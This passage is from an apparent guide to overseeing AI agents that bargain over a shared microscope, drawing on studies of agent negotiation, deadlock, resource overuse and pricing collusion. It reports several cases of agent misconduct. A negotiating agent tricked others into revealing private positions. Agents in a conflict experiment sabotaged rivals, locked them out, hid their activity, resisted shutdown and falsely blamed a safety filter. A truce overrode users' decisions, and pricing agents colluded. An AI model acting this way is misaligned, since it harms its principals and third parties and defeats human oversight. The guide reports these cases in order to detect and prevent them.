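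All these models are now more than a year old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models, including GPT-5.4, thousands of choices between hotels. Five small models picked the first hotel on the list 88 to 100 percent of the time, while the other 23 at least responded to what the hotels offered. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of shopping agents, still reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first. Both studies showed the agent the whole list at once, so neither tested whether the newest models will wait for a second offer, which a lab can test in an afternoon.

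Claims that look like evidence can also persuade an agent. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested an invented brand against a well-known one with identical specifications. Agents chose the invented brand 50 to 73 percent of the time when it came with claims of clinical trials or happy customers, but only about 10 to 13 percent of the time when it came with sales pressure, such as a warning that stocks were low.

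The labs that share the microscope can remove the reward for speed without waiting for better models. A program could hold all offers for a session until noon, then show them to the agent together in random order. Sellers would have to keep their offers open until then, so a lab may occasionally miss a bargain.

### The MIT-led competition

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's instructions affect the bargain. They invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent bargain with every other. Every agent in the 2025 paper ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so differences in the results came from the instructions. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where each side could gain only at the other's expense. The other two, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way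 on whatever mattered less to them. The first account covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the final count was 182,812.

The researchers scored agents on the value they got for themselves, the joint value they created, the other side's impression of them and how quickly they reached a deal. They also had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents but earned fewer points in the deals they closed. In the lease and job scenarios, warm agents earned more points overall. Dominant agents got more out of each completed deal but created less joint value. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent told to win by ruthless tactics. It struggled to gain much because other agents kept walking away. Another agent, told to build rapport like a therapist and then use what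 it learned to get as much value as possible, did well on nearly everything.

The overall winner worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time. Most people know they should prepare like this, but few would do it before each of several hundred negotiations.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself cheated by disguising a request for the other side's private positions as a routine instruction. The other agents often complied, and it then pushed back on any offer worse than what it had learned was possible. The other agents rated it in the bottom 4 percent, so it did not win the overall prize. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so supervisors should assume that professionals know this technique.

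The victims' records would probably look normal at first, showing a valid commitment at a permitted price. Lab A might discover the problem only by noticing that one counterparty always gets a price just inside A's limit. Giving its agent a working limit below the true one would reduce the loss.

### Does a tough agent do better?

Warm agents did better in the competition. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions made no significant difference, and in Project Swap, Anthropic's later book market, tough agents did slightly better. Differences in design may explain the mixed results.

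| | MIT-led competition | Project Deal | Project Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the tone | Competitors, as part of a whole strategy | Participants, if they wished | Researchers, who re-ran the same markets |
| After a failed negotiation | Neither side got a deal | The agent could try someone else | The agent could try someone else |
| Effect of a tough tone | Fewer points overall for cold agents, but more per deal for dominant ones | None that was statistically significant | A slight advantage |

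In Project Deal, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. There were only 69 participants, and it is uncertain how many were aggressive, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

The competition's result is a correlation, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. In Project Swap, the researchers themselves changed the instructions, which is better evidence of cause, although the stakes were low.

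Whether an agent can try someone else may matter most. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 percent of its negotiations and gains 80 credits from each deal, while a tough one closes 60 percent and gains 110. With a single seller, the warm agent gains 0.9 × 80 = 72 credits on average and the tough one 0.6 × 110 = 66. If they can approach a second seller when the first talks fail, the warm agent's average rises to 72 + 0.1 × 72 ≈ 79 and the tough agent's to 66 + 0.4 × 66 ≈ 92.

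Lab A usually has only two other labs to deal with, and it meets them again every week. None of the three experiments tested repeated dealings, where a reputation for ruthlessness could lose a seller more than one sale. Lab A can reasonably start with a polite agent that has firm limits. The choice of model probably deserves more attention than the instructions, since it had a larger effect in both of Anthropic's markets.

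### Bargaining with people

The visiting scientist raises a further question, because an agent that does well against other agents may do badly against a person. Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people play the chip-trading game in groups of three, then gave groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents the same starting chips. The Bayesian agents, the profit-maximising programs that did best in the game, chose each offer by estimating what the chips were worth to the others. The people never played against the software, so the study compares bargaining styles but doesn't show which side would win against the other.

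A group's score was its total gain as a share of the most it could have gained. GPT-4o's groups scored about the same as the human groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scored lower.

The totals were equal, but the behaviour behind them was very different. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and many said afterwards that they wanted to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, in some cases five for one. Many of their offers would have lost the proposer money, and the other players accepted most of them. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

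You can't tell from a total whether an agent is too generous, because whatever one player gives away, another receives. Among three equally generous players, the losses and gains may roughly cancel out. If lab A's agent bargained just as generously with a visitor who held firm, A would steadily lose sessions, but the facility's total might still look fine. Lab A should therefore check its own gain, and the facility manager should check that the same lab isn't always the one that loses.

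The researchers also looked for trades that players had reason to regret. In the worst kind, a player accepted a modest offer and then had too few chips left when a better one arrived. Language models made slightly more of these mistakes than the other players did. An auditor can look for the same mistake in the microscope trades. For example, A might have sold a Tuesday session on Monday morning, hours before someone offered twice as much. One such sale may be bad luck, but repeated cases suggest that the agent sells too early.

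The models in this study are old. The researchers also tried two newer small models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed to make even basic profitable trades.

In the MIT-led competition, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with agents, according to the first account. People's ratings of how the negotiations felt correlated with the agents' ratings (0.54, where 1 is a perfect match), which suggests that both rate a warm tone highly. A pleasant negotiation can still end in a bad price, so a lab should record what its agent gained from people separately from what it gained from other agents.

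### Tracking the share of the gain

A 20 percent share in one deal proves little, so the lab should track its share over many deals. Both sides have to give their reserve values to an auditor they trust, who can calculate the shares and report them without revealing the values. The labs should fix these values before the talks, or a lab could make a poor deal look good by changing its own value afterwards.

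The average also depends on how the auditor counts. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which 18 models each run a simulated business for a year, uses several measures side by side. Here are three opportunities for lab A:

| Opportunity | Worth to A | Seller's lowest price | Result | A's gain | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early session | 900 | 500 | Bought at 820 | 80 of 400 | 20% |
| Processing job | 300 | 200 | Bought at 220 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
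| Second session | 800 | 400 | A's agent walked away | 0 of 400 | 0% |

A's agent kept an average of 50 percent across completed deals, or 33 percent if failed talks count as zero. In total credits, A gained 160 of a possible 900, or 18 percent. The first measure makes a tough agent look best because it leaves out the deals the agent lost. The last is closest to what the lab cares about, though no agent could expect to reach 100 percent, because that would require every seller to accept its lowest price.

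Shares also vary by chance. If A's share typically differs from its average by 20 percentage points, an average over 25 deals has a margin of error of about 8 points. A fall from 50 to 45 percent between one set of 25 deals and the next could be chance, but a fall to 38 percent is worth investigating.

The auditor should then compare A's results across counterparties. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a typical model's share differed by only about 9 points between types of supplier, less than it differed between models. If A does badly against everyone, its agent or mandate is the likely cause. If it does badly only against B, then B's agent may be more skilful or may have learned A's limits. A sudden drop in A's results against both B and C could also mean that the two are fixing prices.

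### Running the negotiation again

The lab can test whether a different model would have done better by repeating the negotiation, as Anthropic did in Project Swap. For a single important purchase, lab A could run its agent 20 times with the original model and 20 times with another, using the same mandate and seller.

Both sets of runs are needed to separate the effect of the model from luck. Suppose the actual price was 820 credits, and the repeated runs average 790 with the original model and 720 with the other. The choice of model then accounts for 70 credits of the 100-credit difference between 820 and 720, and the other 30 were bad luck in that particular negotiation. Without the original model's runs, a reviewer could wrongly attribute all 100 to the choice of model.

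The comparison should account for what the purchase was worth to the lab as well as its price. Given the same hotel options, Kireyev's models spent averages ranging from $247 to $393 a night, but the more expensive hotels they chose tended to have better reviews. A lab that wanted the cheapest acceptable room would prefer the model that averaged $247, while another traveller might prefer the one that averaged $393.

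The difficulty is getting the seller to take part. Lab B may not want Lab A to bargain with B's agent 40 times, since A could learn B's reserve value that way. The facility could run both agents on its own computer and tell each lab only its own results. Otherwise A needs a stand-in for B, and the prices will be only as realistic as the stand-in. A can still compare two models fairly by testing both against the same stand-in.

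### Comparing the week with the best feasible schedule

The manager also needs to know whether the labs as a group missed good trades, which no single lab's share reveals. Qian, Zhu and colleagues computed the best feasible result for each game by searching for the division of the chips with the highest total value, on condition that nobody ended up worse off than at the start. The same method works for three sessions at the microscope:

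| | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 900 | 400 | 200 |
| Worth to B | 700 | 600 | 300 |
| Worth to C | 500 | 450 | 400 |

Suppose B starts with Monday, C with Wednesday and A with Friday, which is worth 700 + 450 + 200 = 1,350 credits in total. A's agent then trades its Friday and 100 credits for C's Wednesday. Both labs gain, and the total rises to 1,500. The best schedule gives Monday to A, Wednesday to B and Friday to C, for a total of 1,900. The agents therefore achieved

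(1,500 − 1,350) ÷ (1,900 − 1,350) = 150 ÷ 550 ≈ 27 percent

of the possible gain. The payment doesn't affect the total, because it only moves credits from A to C.

The calculation also shows which trade the agents missed. Swapping A's Wednesday for B's Monday would have gained A 500 credits and cost B 100, so both would have been better off if A had paid B anything between 100 and 500 credits. The manager can check the log to see whether either agent proposed this swap. If neither did, the agents may have stopped looking too soon. If A offered 150 credits and B refused, B may have been holding out for more.

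This check also requires the labs to reveal their values, so an auditor should do it after the week has ended. The values should have no effect on later allocations, or the labs will have a reason to exaggerate them. With only three sessions, the auditor can compare all six possible schedules by hand. For a full week with operators and processing jobs, a program can search the possible schedules.

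## Preventing overload and conflict over the resource

The microscope can stand idle even when every agent bargains well and keeps to its mandate, because the agents may still overload the booking system, hold resources that others are waiting for, or undo each other's work.

### Flooding

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, the agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. At that rate, 22 programs could send 2.4 million requests in about an hour.

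An agent that asks twice as often as its rivals is more likely to catch a free place, so each agent has a reason to ask more often. Once they all do, none has a better chance than before, and the system mostly refuses requests. The early sign is a rise in the number of requests per accepted booking. If that number climbs from three to thirty in a morning, the facility manager should find out who is sending the requests.

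The booking system can prevent a flood in three steps:

1. *Set a quota for each lab*, such as 60 requests an hour. It has to cover all the lab's agents together, or the lab could start ten helpers and send ten times as many.
2. *Lengthen the wait after each refusal.* The agent waits one minute, then two, then four, and so on. An agent that gets nothing but refusals sends six requests in the first hour.
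3. *Keep a waiting list.* When a session becomes free, the system draws lots among the labs on the list, so asking more often gains nothing.

As with spending limits, software outside the agents should enforce these rules. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, makes the same point. The visiting scientist's emails should have their own allowance so that heavy traffic from the labs can't crowd them out.

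### Why copies of one model make the same choice

What an agent does depends on the model, the software around it and the text it has been given to work with. Copies that share all three tend to act alike, even when they have a huge range of options. Anthropic saw this repeatedly:

- When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
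- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Asked to create something impressive, more than half of a group built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all betrayed each other at the same time.

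Anthropic expects more variety outside the experiment, where agents have different histories and often run on different models. But three labs that rent the same model and want the same microscope would be in a fairly similar situation to the one in the experiment.

Suppose four users each try for a session with probability one quarter. The table compares users who choose independently with copies that all make the same choice.

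| Number who try | Independent users | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 75% |
| Exactly one | 42% | 0% |
| Two or more | 26% | 25% |

Clashes are about equally common, but the copies never leave the session to a single user. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) connects this to the El Farol problem, a puzzle about people who want to visit a bar only when it isn't crowded. If they all reason alike, the bar alternates between packed and empty.

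Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for between one and six places. In the most elaborate version, they usually split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent in neither. Overload was near zero when more than about 60 percent of the agents could have a place, and severe when fewer than half could. Johnson advises using identical, cheap software when places are scarce. That advice relies on a calculated baseline in which each agent chose independently at random, with probabilities based on the true number of places per agent. Real copies of one model would not necessarily know that number or choose independently, and the identical agents that learned from experience performed worst.

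The manager should still watch the ratio of places to users, but calculate it for each session. Ten sessions for 13 requests gives an overall ratio of 0.77, which looks comfortable, but if all four users want Monday morning, the ratio for that session is 0.25.

### Deadlock

In a *deadlock*, each party holds something that another needs and waits for something that another holds. It could happen at the microscope like this:

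1. At 9:00, lab A's agent reserves the Tuesday session. At the same moment, lab B's agent reserves the only operator for those hours.
2. At 9:01, A's agent asks for the operator and B's asks for the session. The system tells both to wait.
3. Each agent keeps what it has, because giving it up would mean starting again.
4. On Tuesday the microscope and the operator are both idle.

A deadlock needs four conditions at once. Only one lab can use each thing at a time, labs keep one thing while waiting for another, nobody can take a thing away, and the waiting forms a circle. Removing any of the last three is enough, and the facility has several ways to do so:

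| Rule | What happens to A and B |
|---|---|
| Reserve the session first, then the operator | B finds the session taken and never reserves the operator, so A gets both |
| Reserve both in one request or get neither | The first request to arrive gets both |
| Reservations lapse after ten minutes unless the lab has everything it needs | Both agents lose their reservations and can try again |
| A program looks for circles of waiting and cancels the latest reservation in each | One agent loses its reservation and the other goes ahead |

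The third rule is a *time-limited lock*, and it needs a random delay to work well. If both locks lapse at 9:10 and both agents immediately repeat the same requests, they are stuck again. If each agent instead waits a random whole number of minutes from one to ten, they will choose the same number one time in ten, and three times in a row one time in a thousand. A program should draw the number, because two copies of one model might "randomly" choose the same one. Once a lab has both the session and the operator, the lock must become a firm booking, or it could lapse while a sample is in the microscope.

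*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the classic version of this problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with five forks between them, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. When all five acted at once, deadlock rates ranged from 25 percent of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13 percent of runs. The test counted a deadlock as soon as each agent held one fork, so some of these deadlocks might have cleared.

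The researchers then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Runs in deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

With only one round of announcements, all five agents can announce the same plan and have no chance to revise it. The fixed ordering rule produced the most meals and needed no extra messages, so the labs should try a rule of this kind first. Each successful change was tested in only 20 runs, so the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16 percent.

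Newer models still deadlock. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the same researchers had agents take turns in a shuffled order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 percent and scored higher overall than Gemini or GPT, but its philosophers never ate. The scoring gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock, whether or not any philosopher ate.

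Anthropic's game-building test is a milder example. With 80 agents, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because their agents stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and finished their changes. The manager should therefore count completed imaging runs as well as conflicts, because the labs could avoid every conflict by never lending each other an operator.

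### Endless renegotiation

Software agents can reopen a settled deal in a second. If agent A swaps its Tuesday slot for agent B's Thursday slot, B passes the Tuesday slot to agent C, and C offers it back to A, the schedule may be back where it started by noon.

If every swap benefits both labs and hurts nobody else, the total value of the schedule rises each time, so an earlier schedule can't recur. If one does, either an agent has misjudged a swap, a lab keeps changing its mind, or the swaps are hurting someone else, who then reopens them. The manager can use a program to detect repeated schedules or a commitment that has reached its ninth version.

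A small fee per change would stop most of this. In the earlier example with three sessions, the best schedule was worth 550 credits more than the starting one, so at 20 credits a swap, no more than 27 swaps could be worth making. The fee also blocks improvements worth less than 20 credits, which seems acceptable. The labs can also add a limit of two changes per commitment and the deadline after which counteroffers stop.

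### Overuse of a shared stock

Some resources renew themselves if users leave enough behind. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each month, the agents decide privately how much to take and can discuss it afterwards.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100. If five agents take 10 tons each, they leave 50, which grows back to 100. If each takes 12 tons, two more than the lake can replace, they leave 40, which grows to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grows to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons again and empty the lake.

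Most groups in the 2024 study exhausted the resource. One helpful prompt told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that agents may otherwise fail to foresee the long-term effects of their own choices.

Later models have the same weakness when supplies are tight. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model act as electricity users sharing a reserve. Each copy had orders to keep its own power on, and the copies couldn't communicate. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate, every group drained the reserve and had worse service later.

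The agents could have sustained the reserve by cutting some of their demand. The researchers calculated that even selfish users would have done so if they had valued each round's service at 95 percent of the previous round's. The agents instead behaved as if they cared much less about the future. These were mostly small models with no way to make an agreement, so agents that can negotiate may do better.

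The reserve renewed fastest when half full. Below that level, each withdrawal also slows the next renewal, so a drop below half is an early warning even if each request looks modest.

The operators' willingness to work evenings is closer to this kind of stock than microscope sessions are, because an unused session can't be saved for later. If the agents book every evening for a month, the operators may stop volunteering, so the manager should cap the total number of evening shifts and divide it among the labs.

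Letting the agents set the cap themselves is risky. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote and voted on rules for a GovSim fishery. In the harshest version, fishing alone couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost always voted them down. This suggests that agents can identify an unpleasant solution and still not adopt it, although refusing to expel a colleague is hardly a fault.

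### Two pricing rules and a $23 million book

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen wrote in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a colleague had gone to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, he reported, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Each seller had a simple rule. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Bordeebook then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, which would explain the markup. Together, the rules multiplied both prices each day by

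0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a price doubles about every three days and can climb from $100 to over $23 million in about 52 days. The book's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts that someone at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's rule lowered its own price to $134.97 in response.

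Each rule was sensible on its own. Prices spiralled upward because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If it had been below 1, they would have fallen towards zero. Neither seller could have found the fault by checking its own rule, but a price ceiling in either rule would have stopped the rise.

At the microscope, two agents with these rules could raise the price of a session from 300 credits to more than 3,000 in ten rounds, which might take ten seconds. Each lab should set a lowest and a highest asking price for its agent, and base both on recent completed sales rather than other agents' offers. The manager can look for prices that keep rising by the same percentage while nobody buys. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) compares the book with the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trades were actually completed. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move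 too far.

### Open conflict

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have incompatible orders. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program, the first in Rust, the second in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

The agents quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and disguised their own activity. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

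- *Force*: one agent locked the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one gave up.
- *Truce*: all of them agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- *No settlement*: they never resolved it.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. That figure overstates how well Mythos 5 did, because it includes runs in which one agent locked the others out before relenting. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, ahead of some more capable models.

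The researchers created the conflict and gave the agents administrator rights, so these figures don't measure how often such fights happen in ordinary use. But Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, describes an unplanned fight. Agents working on maths problems had accidentally started in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many shut down their rivals and tried to avoid being shut down. Some wrongly blamed a safety filter for the interruptions.

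Early signs of conflict over the microscope would include bookings that keep disappearing and reappearing, or an agent that keeps restarting the same job. The booking system should never allow one lab's agent to cancel another lab's booking or change that lab's access. If the migrating agents had lacked administrator rights, they could still have overwritten each other's work, but they couldn't have locked each other out.

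### A truce at the users' expense

Some truces raise a harder problem. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. The Rust agent noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win, and that it should avoid appearing to choose a convenient measure. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the work their users had ordered.

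The contest was much better than sabotage, and no result could have satisfied all three users. It also produced a working program and some evidence about which version was fastest. But speed is the wrong test if, for example, a user wants Go because the staff know it. *The Agents Called a Truce* concludes that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed because the agents took over a decision that belonged to the users.

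An agent can give something up without breaching its mandate. Lab C's agent may lose a session in an auction, because C accepted the auction's rules and set a reserve value. The migrating agents had no such permission. They could properly have stopped fighting, run the contest and sent the results to their users, but they breached their mandate by treating the result as final.

In other runs, agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in, which is what a lab should want. Training agents to do this reliably may be difficult. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that we want agents to stay loyal to their own task instead of a group's, but not to be so determined that they start fights over shared resources.

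### Who is active and who decides

The migrating agents started fighting before they knew what the others were trying to do. A shared register would have told them, and a person with authority over all three orders could have chosen a language in a minute. The facility could set this up as follows:

1. Before an agent changes anything, it registers its lab, its ID, what it intends to change and a person to contact. It renews the entry every five minutes, so that an agent that has crashed soon drops off the list.
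2. A program looks for two entries that would change the same session, operator booking or file. If it finds any, it blocks both changes and lets the agents' other work continue.
3. Each agent sends its contact both entries and a list of what it has already done.
4. A named person settles the matter by a set time. If both agents belong to lab A, this is the head of lab A. If they belong to different labs, it is someone whom the labs chose beforehand, with a deputy for holidays.
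5. If nobody answers in time, the existing booking stands.

Each entry should describe the change only by its resource and times, so that it doesn't reveal information that the lab's mandate keeps confidential. The fifth rule favours whoever booked first, which may tempt labs to book before they have worked out what they need. A limit on how many unused bookings each lab can hold would reduce this temptation.

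The named person also needs the power to enforce a decision. In Anthropic's game-building test, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference to the results. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the chief executive having only a title, with no power to cancel work or control a budget. At the microscope, the person who settles a dispute should be able to change the booking without waiting for either agent to agree.

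## Detecting collusion and terms nobody chose

When agents compete for the microscope, the log shows refused requests and cancelled bookings. Once they stop competing, every booking goes through, so the manager also has to watch for cooperation that harms somebody else.

### Three ways in which agents come to act together

Agents can make an *explicit agreement*. In the earlier auction of two sessions, labs A, B and C bid 900, 700 and 500 credits. If C's agent stays out by arrangement, the price that A and B each pay falls from 500 credits to zero, and the facility loses 1,000. C gives up nothing that week, because it would have lost anyway, but it will want a turn at winning. Suppose the labs take turns to stay out and the sessions are worth the same to them every week. Over three weeks, each lab wins two sessions and pays nothing:

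| Credits over three weeks | Competing | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's gain | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Lab B's gain | 600 | 1,400 |
| Lab C's gain | 0 | 1,000 |
| The facility's income | 3,000 | 0 |
| Total | 4,800 | 4,200 |

All three labs do better at the facility's expense. Another 600 credits of value disappear because some sessions go to labs that need them less.

*Learned coordination* needs no messages. Each agent learns that undercutting a rival brings retaliation, so it stops doing so. The harm again falls on the other side of the market, where customers pay too much or a facility receives too little, but there is no plan for an auditor to find.

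A *convention* is a term that spreads through many separate deals, each of which somebody authorised. Suppose the labs' agents come to treat an offer as refused if nobody answers within a minute. That suits software, but the visiting scientist, who reads email once a day, never gets a swap. A convention hurts the people it fits badly, often newcomers or people without an agent, even if it enriches nobody.

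Much coordination is welcome. Nobody loses when the labs match sessions with operators or spread out their requests instead of all asking for Monday morning. Even taking turns is fine if the sessions are free and the visitor also gets a turn. The manager should ask whether the coordination leaves anyone outside the group worse off, and whether the people responsible for the rules have agreed to it.

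### How prices rise without messages

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested simple learning programs that started with no knowledge of their market and could not communicate. In the main version, two sellers set their prices at the same moment, over and over. Each program kept a table that estimated, for every recent combination of prices, how much profit each possible next price would bring in the long run. After each round it corrected one entry:

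new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. With α at 0.1, δ at 0.95, an old estimate of 50, a profit of 4 and a best next estimate of 60, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.95 × 60) = 51.1. The programs also tried random prices to keep learning.

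The pricing programs ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would, but far more than the *competitive level*, the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price in a single round. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at the high price, and a seller that cuts its price earns 15 in that round and 6 in each of the next two. The cut gains the seller 5 at first and then loses it 8, so it is profitable only if the seller gives little weight to later rounds.

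Prices were lower with three or four sellers, but still high. But the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, and a weekly auction has only 52 rounds a year.

Calvano and colleagues also warn that high prices alone do not prove collusion. In an earlier study by other researchers, programs with no memory had learned badly and restricted their output even more than programs that could remember and punish. A manager who finds a suspicious price should therefore also look for retaliation.

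Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. Both agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also told them not to do anything to undermine profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive prices, and said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

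The researchers ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents in the first version consistently answered yes when asked whether undercutting sells more, so their higher prices were not due to ignorance of this.

To find a cause, the researchers went back into finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war. On average, this raised the agent's next price by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore push prices up, but the effect is probably too small to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 also priced above the competitive level, and GPT-4 agents colluded in auctions.

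A lab that tells its agent not to start a bidding war may unintentionally produce the same effect. Asking the agent whether it would collude is no safeguard, because ChatGPT assured Fish and colleagues that it would not help them do so. The effect varies between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again raised prices, but the second left them slightly below the competitive level on average.

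In the August 2026 study that included the flooded job queue and the migration fights, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all of them bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war would burn everyone's margin. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

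Matching prices can also result from fierce competition, since sellers with equal costs may all end up charging just above cost. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't report how far the matched prices were above wholesale. The price floors are much stronger evidence of collusion, because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

Real sellers differ more than these did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

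| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants profit now | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, so using models of unequal strength does not prevent collusion. Three sellers took longer than two to raise prices but reached the highest prices of all, which is a concern for the microscope because three labs share it. The labs are buyers in the facility's auction, so the percentages don't carry over, but the same pressures apply.

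### Testing for a rotation

The auction log shows who stayed out each week. Suppose exactly one lab stays out every week for six weeks, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. If the absent lab were random each week, there would be 3⁶ = 729 equally likely sequences. The three labs can take their turns in six different orders, and the first three weeks fix the rest, so a perfect rotation would occur by chance with probability

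6 ÷ 729 ≈ 0.8 percent.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, since it would produce this rotation only 0.8 percent of the time, but the probability that the labs are innocent also depends on how common collusion is. Suppose one group of labs in a hundred rotates by arrangement and the others stay out at random. Among 10,000 groups, 100 would rotate by arrangement and about 81 by luck, so 55 percent of the rotations would be arranged.

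Labs can also rotate for honest reasons. For example, each may spend every third week preparing samples. If that makes one in twenty honest groups rotate, another 495 groups show the same pattern, and only about 15 percent of rotations are arranged. The manager still has to rule out other innocent explanations, because the test rules out only one.

It also misses a slightly more careful cartel. If the labs agree to stay out twice each in a jumbled order, random absences would produce the same kind of pattern 12 percent of the time. A manager who checks eight separate six-week periods also has about a 6 percent chance of finding a perfect rotation by luck in at least one of them.

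A manager who finds a rotation should check other records to see whether C had samples ready when it stayed out, and whether lab A lent it an operator for free that week. An auditor who has the labs' reserve values can also check whether C skipped a session that was worth 500 credits to it. These checks can't distinguish an agreement from learned coordination, so the auditor also needs the agents' messages.

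### Why checking each agent is not enough

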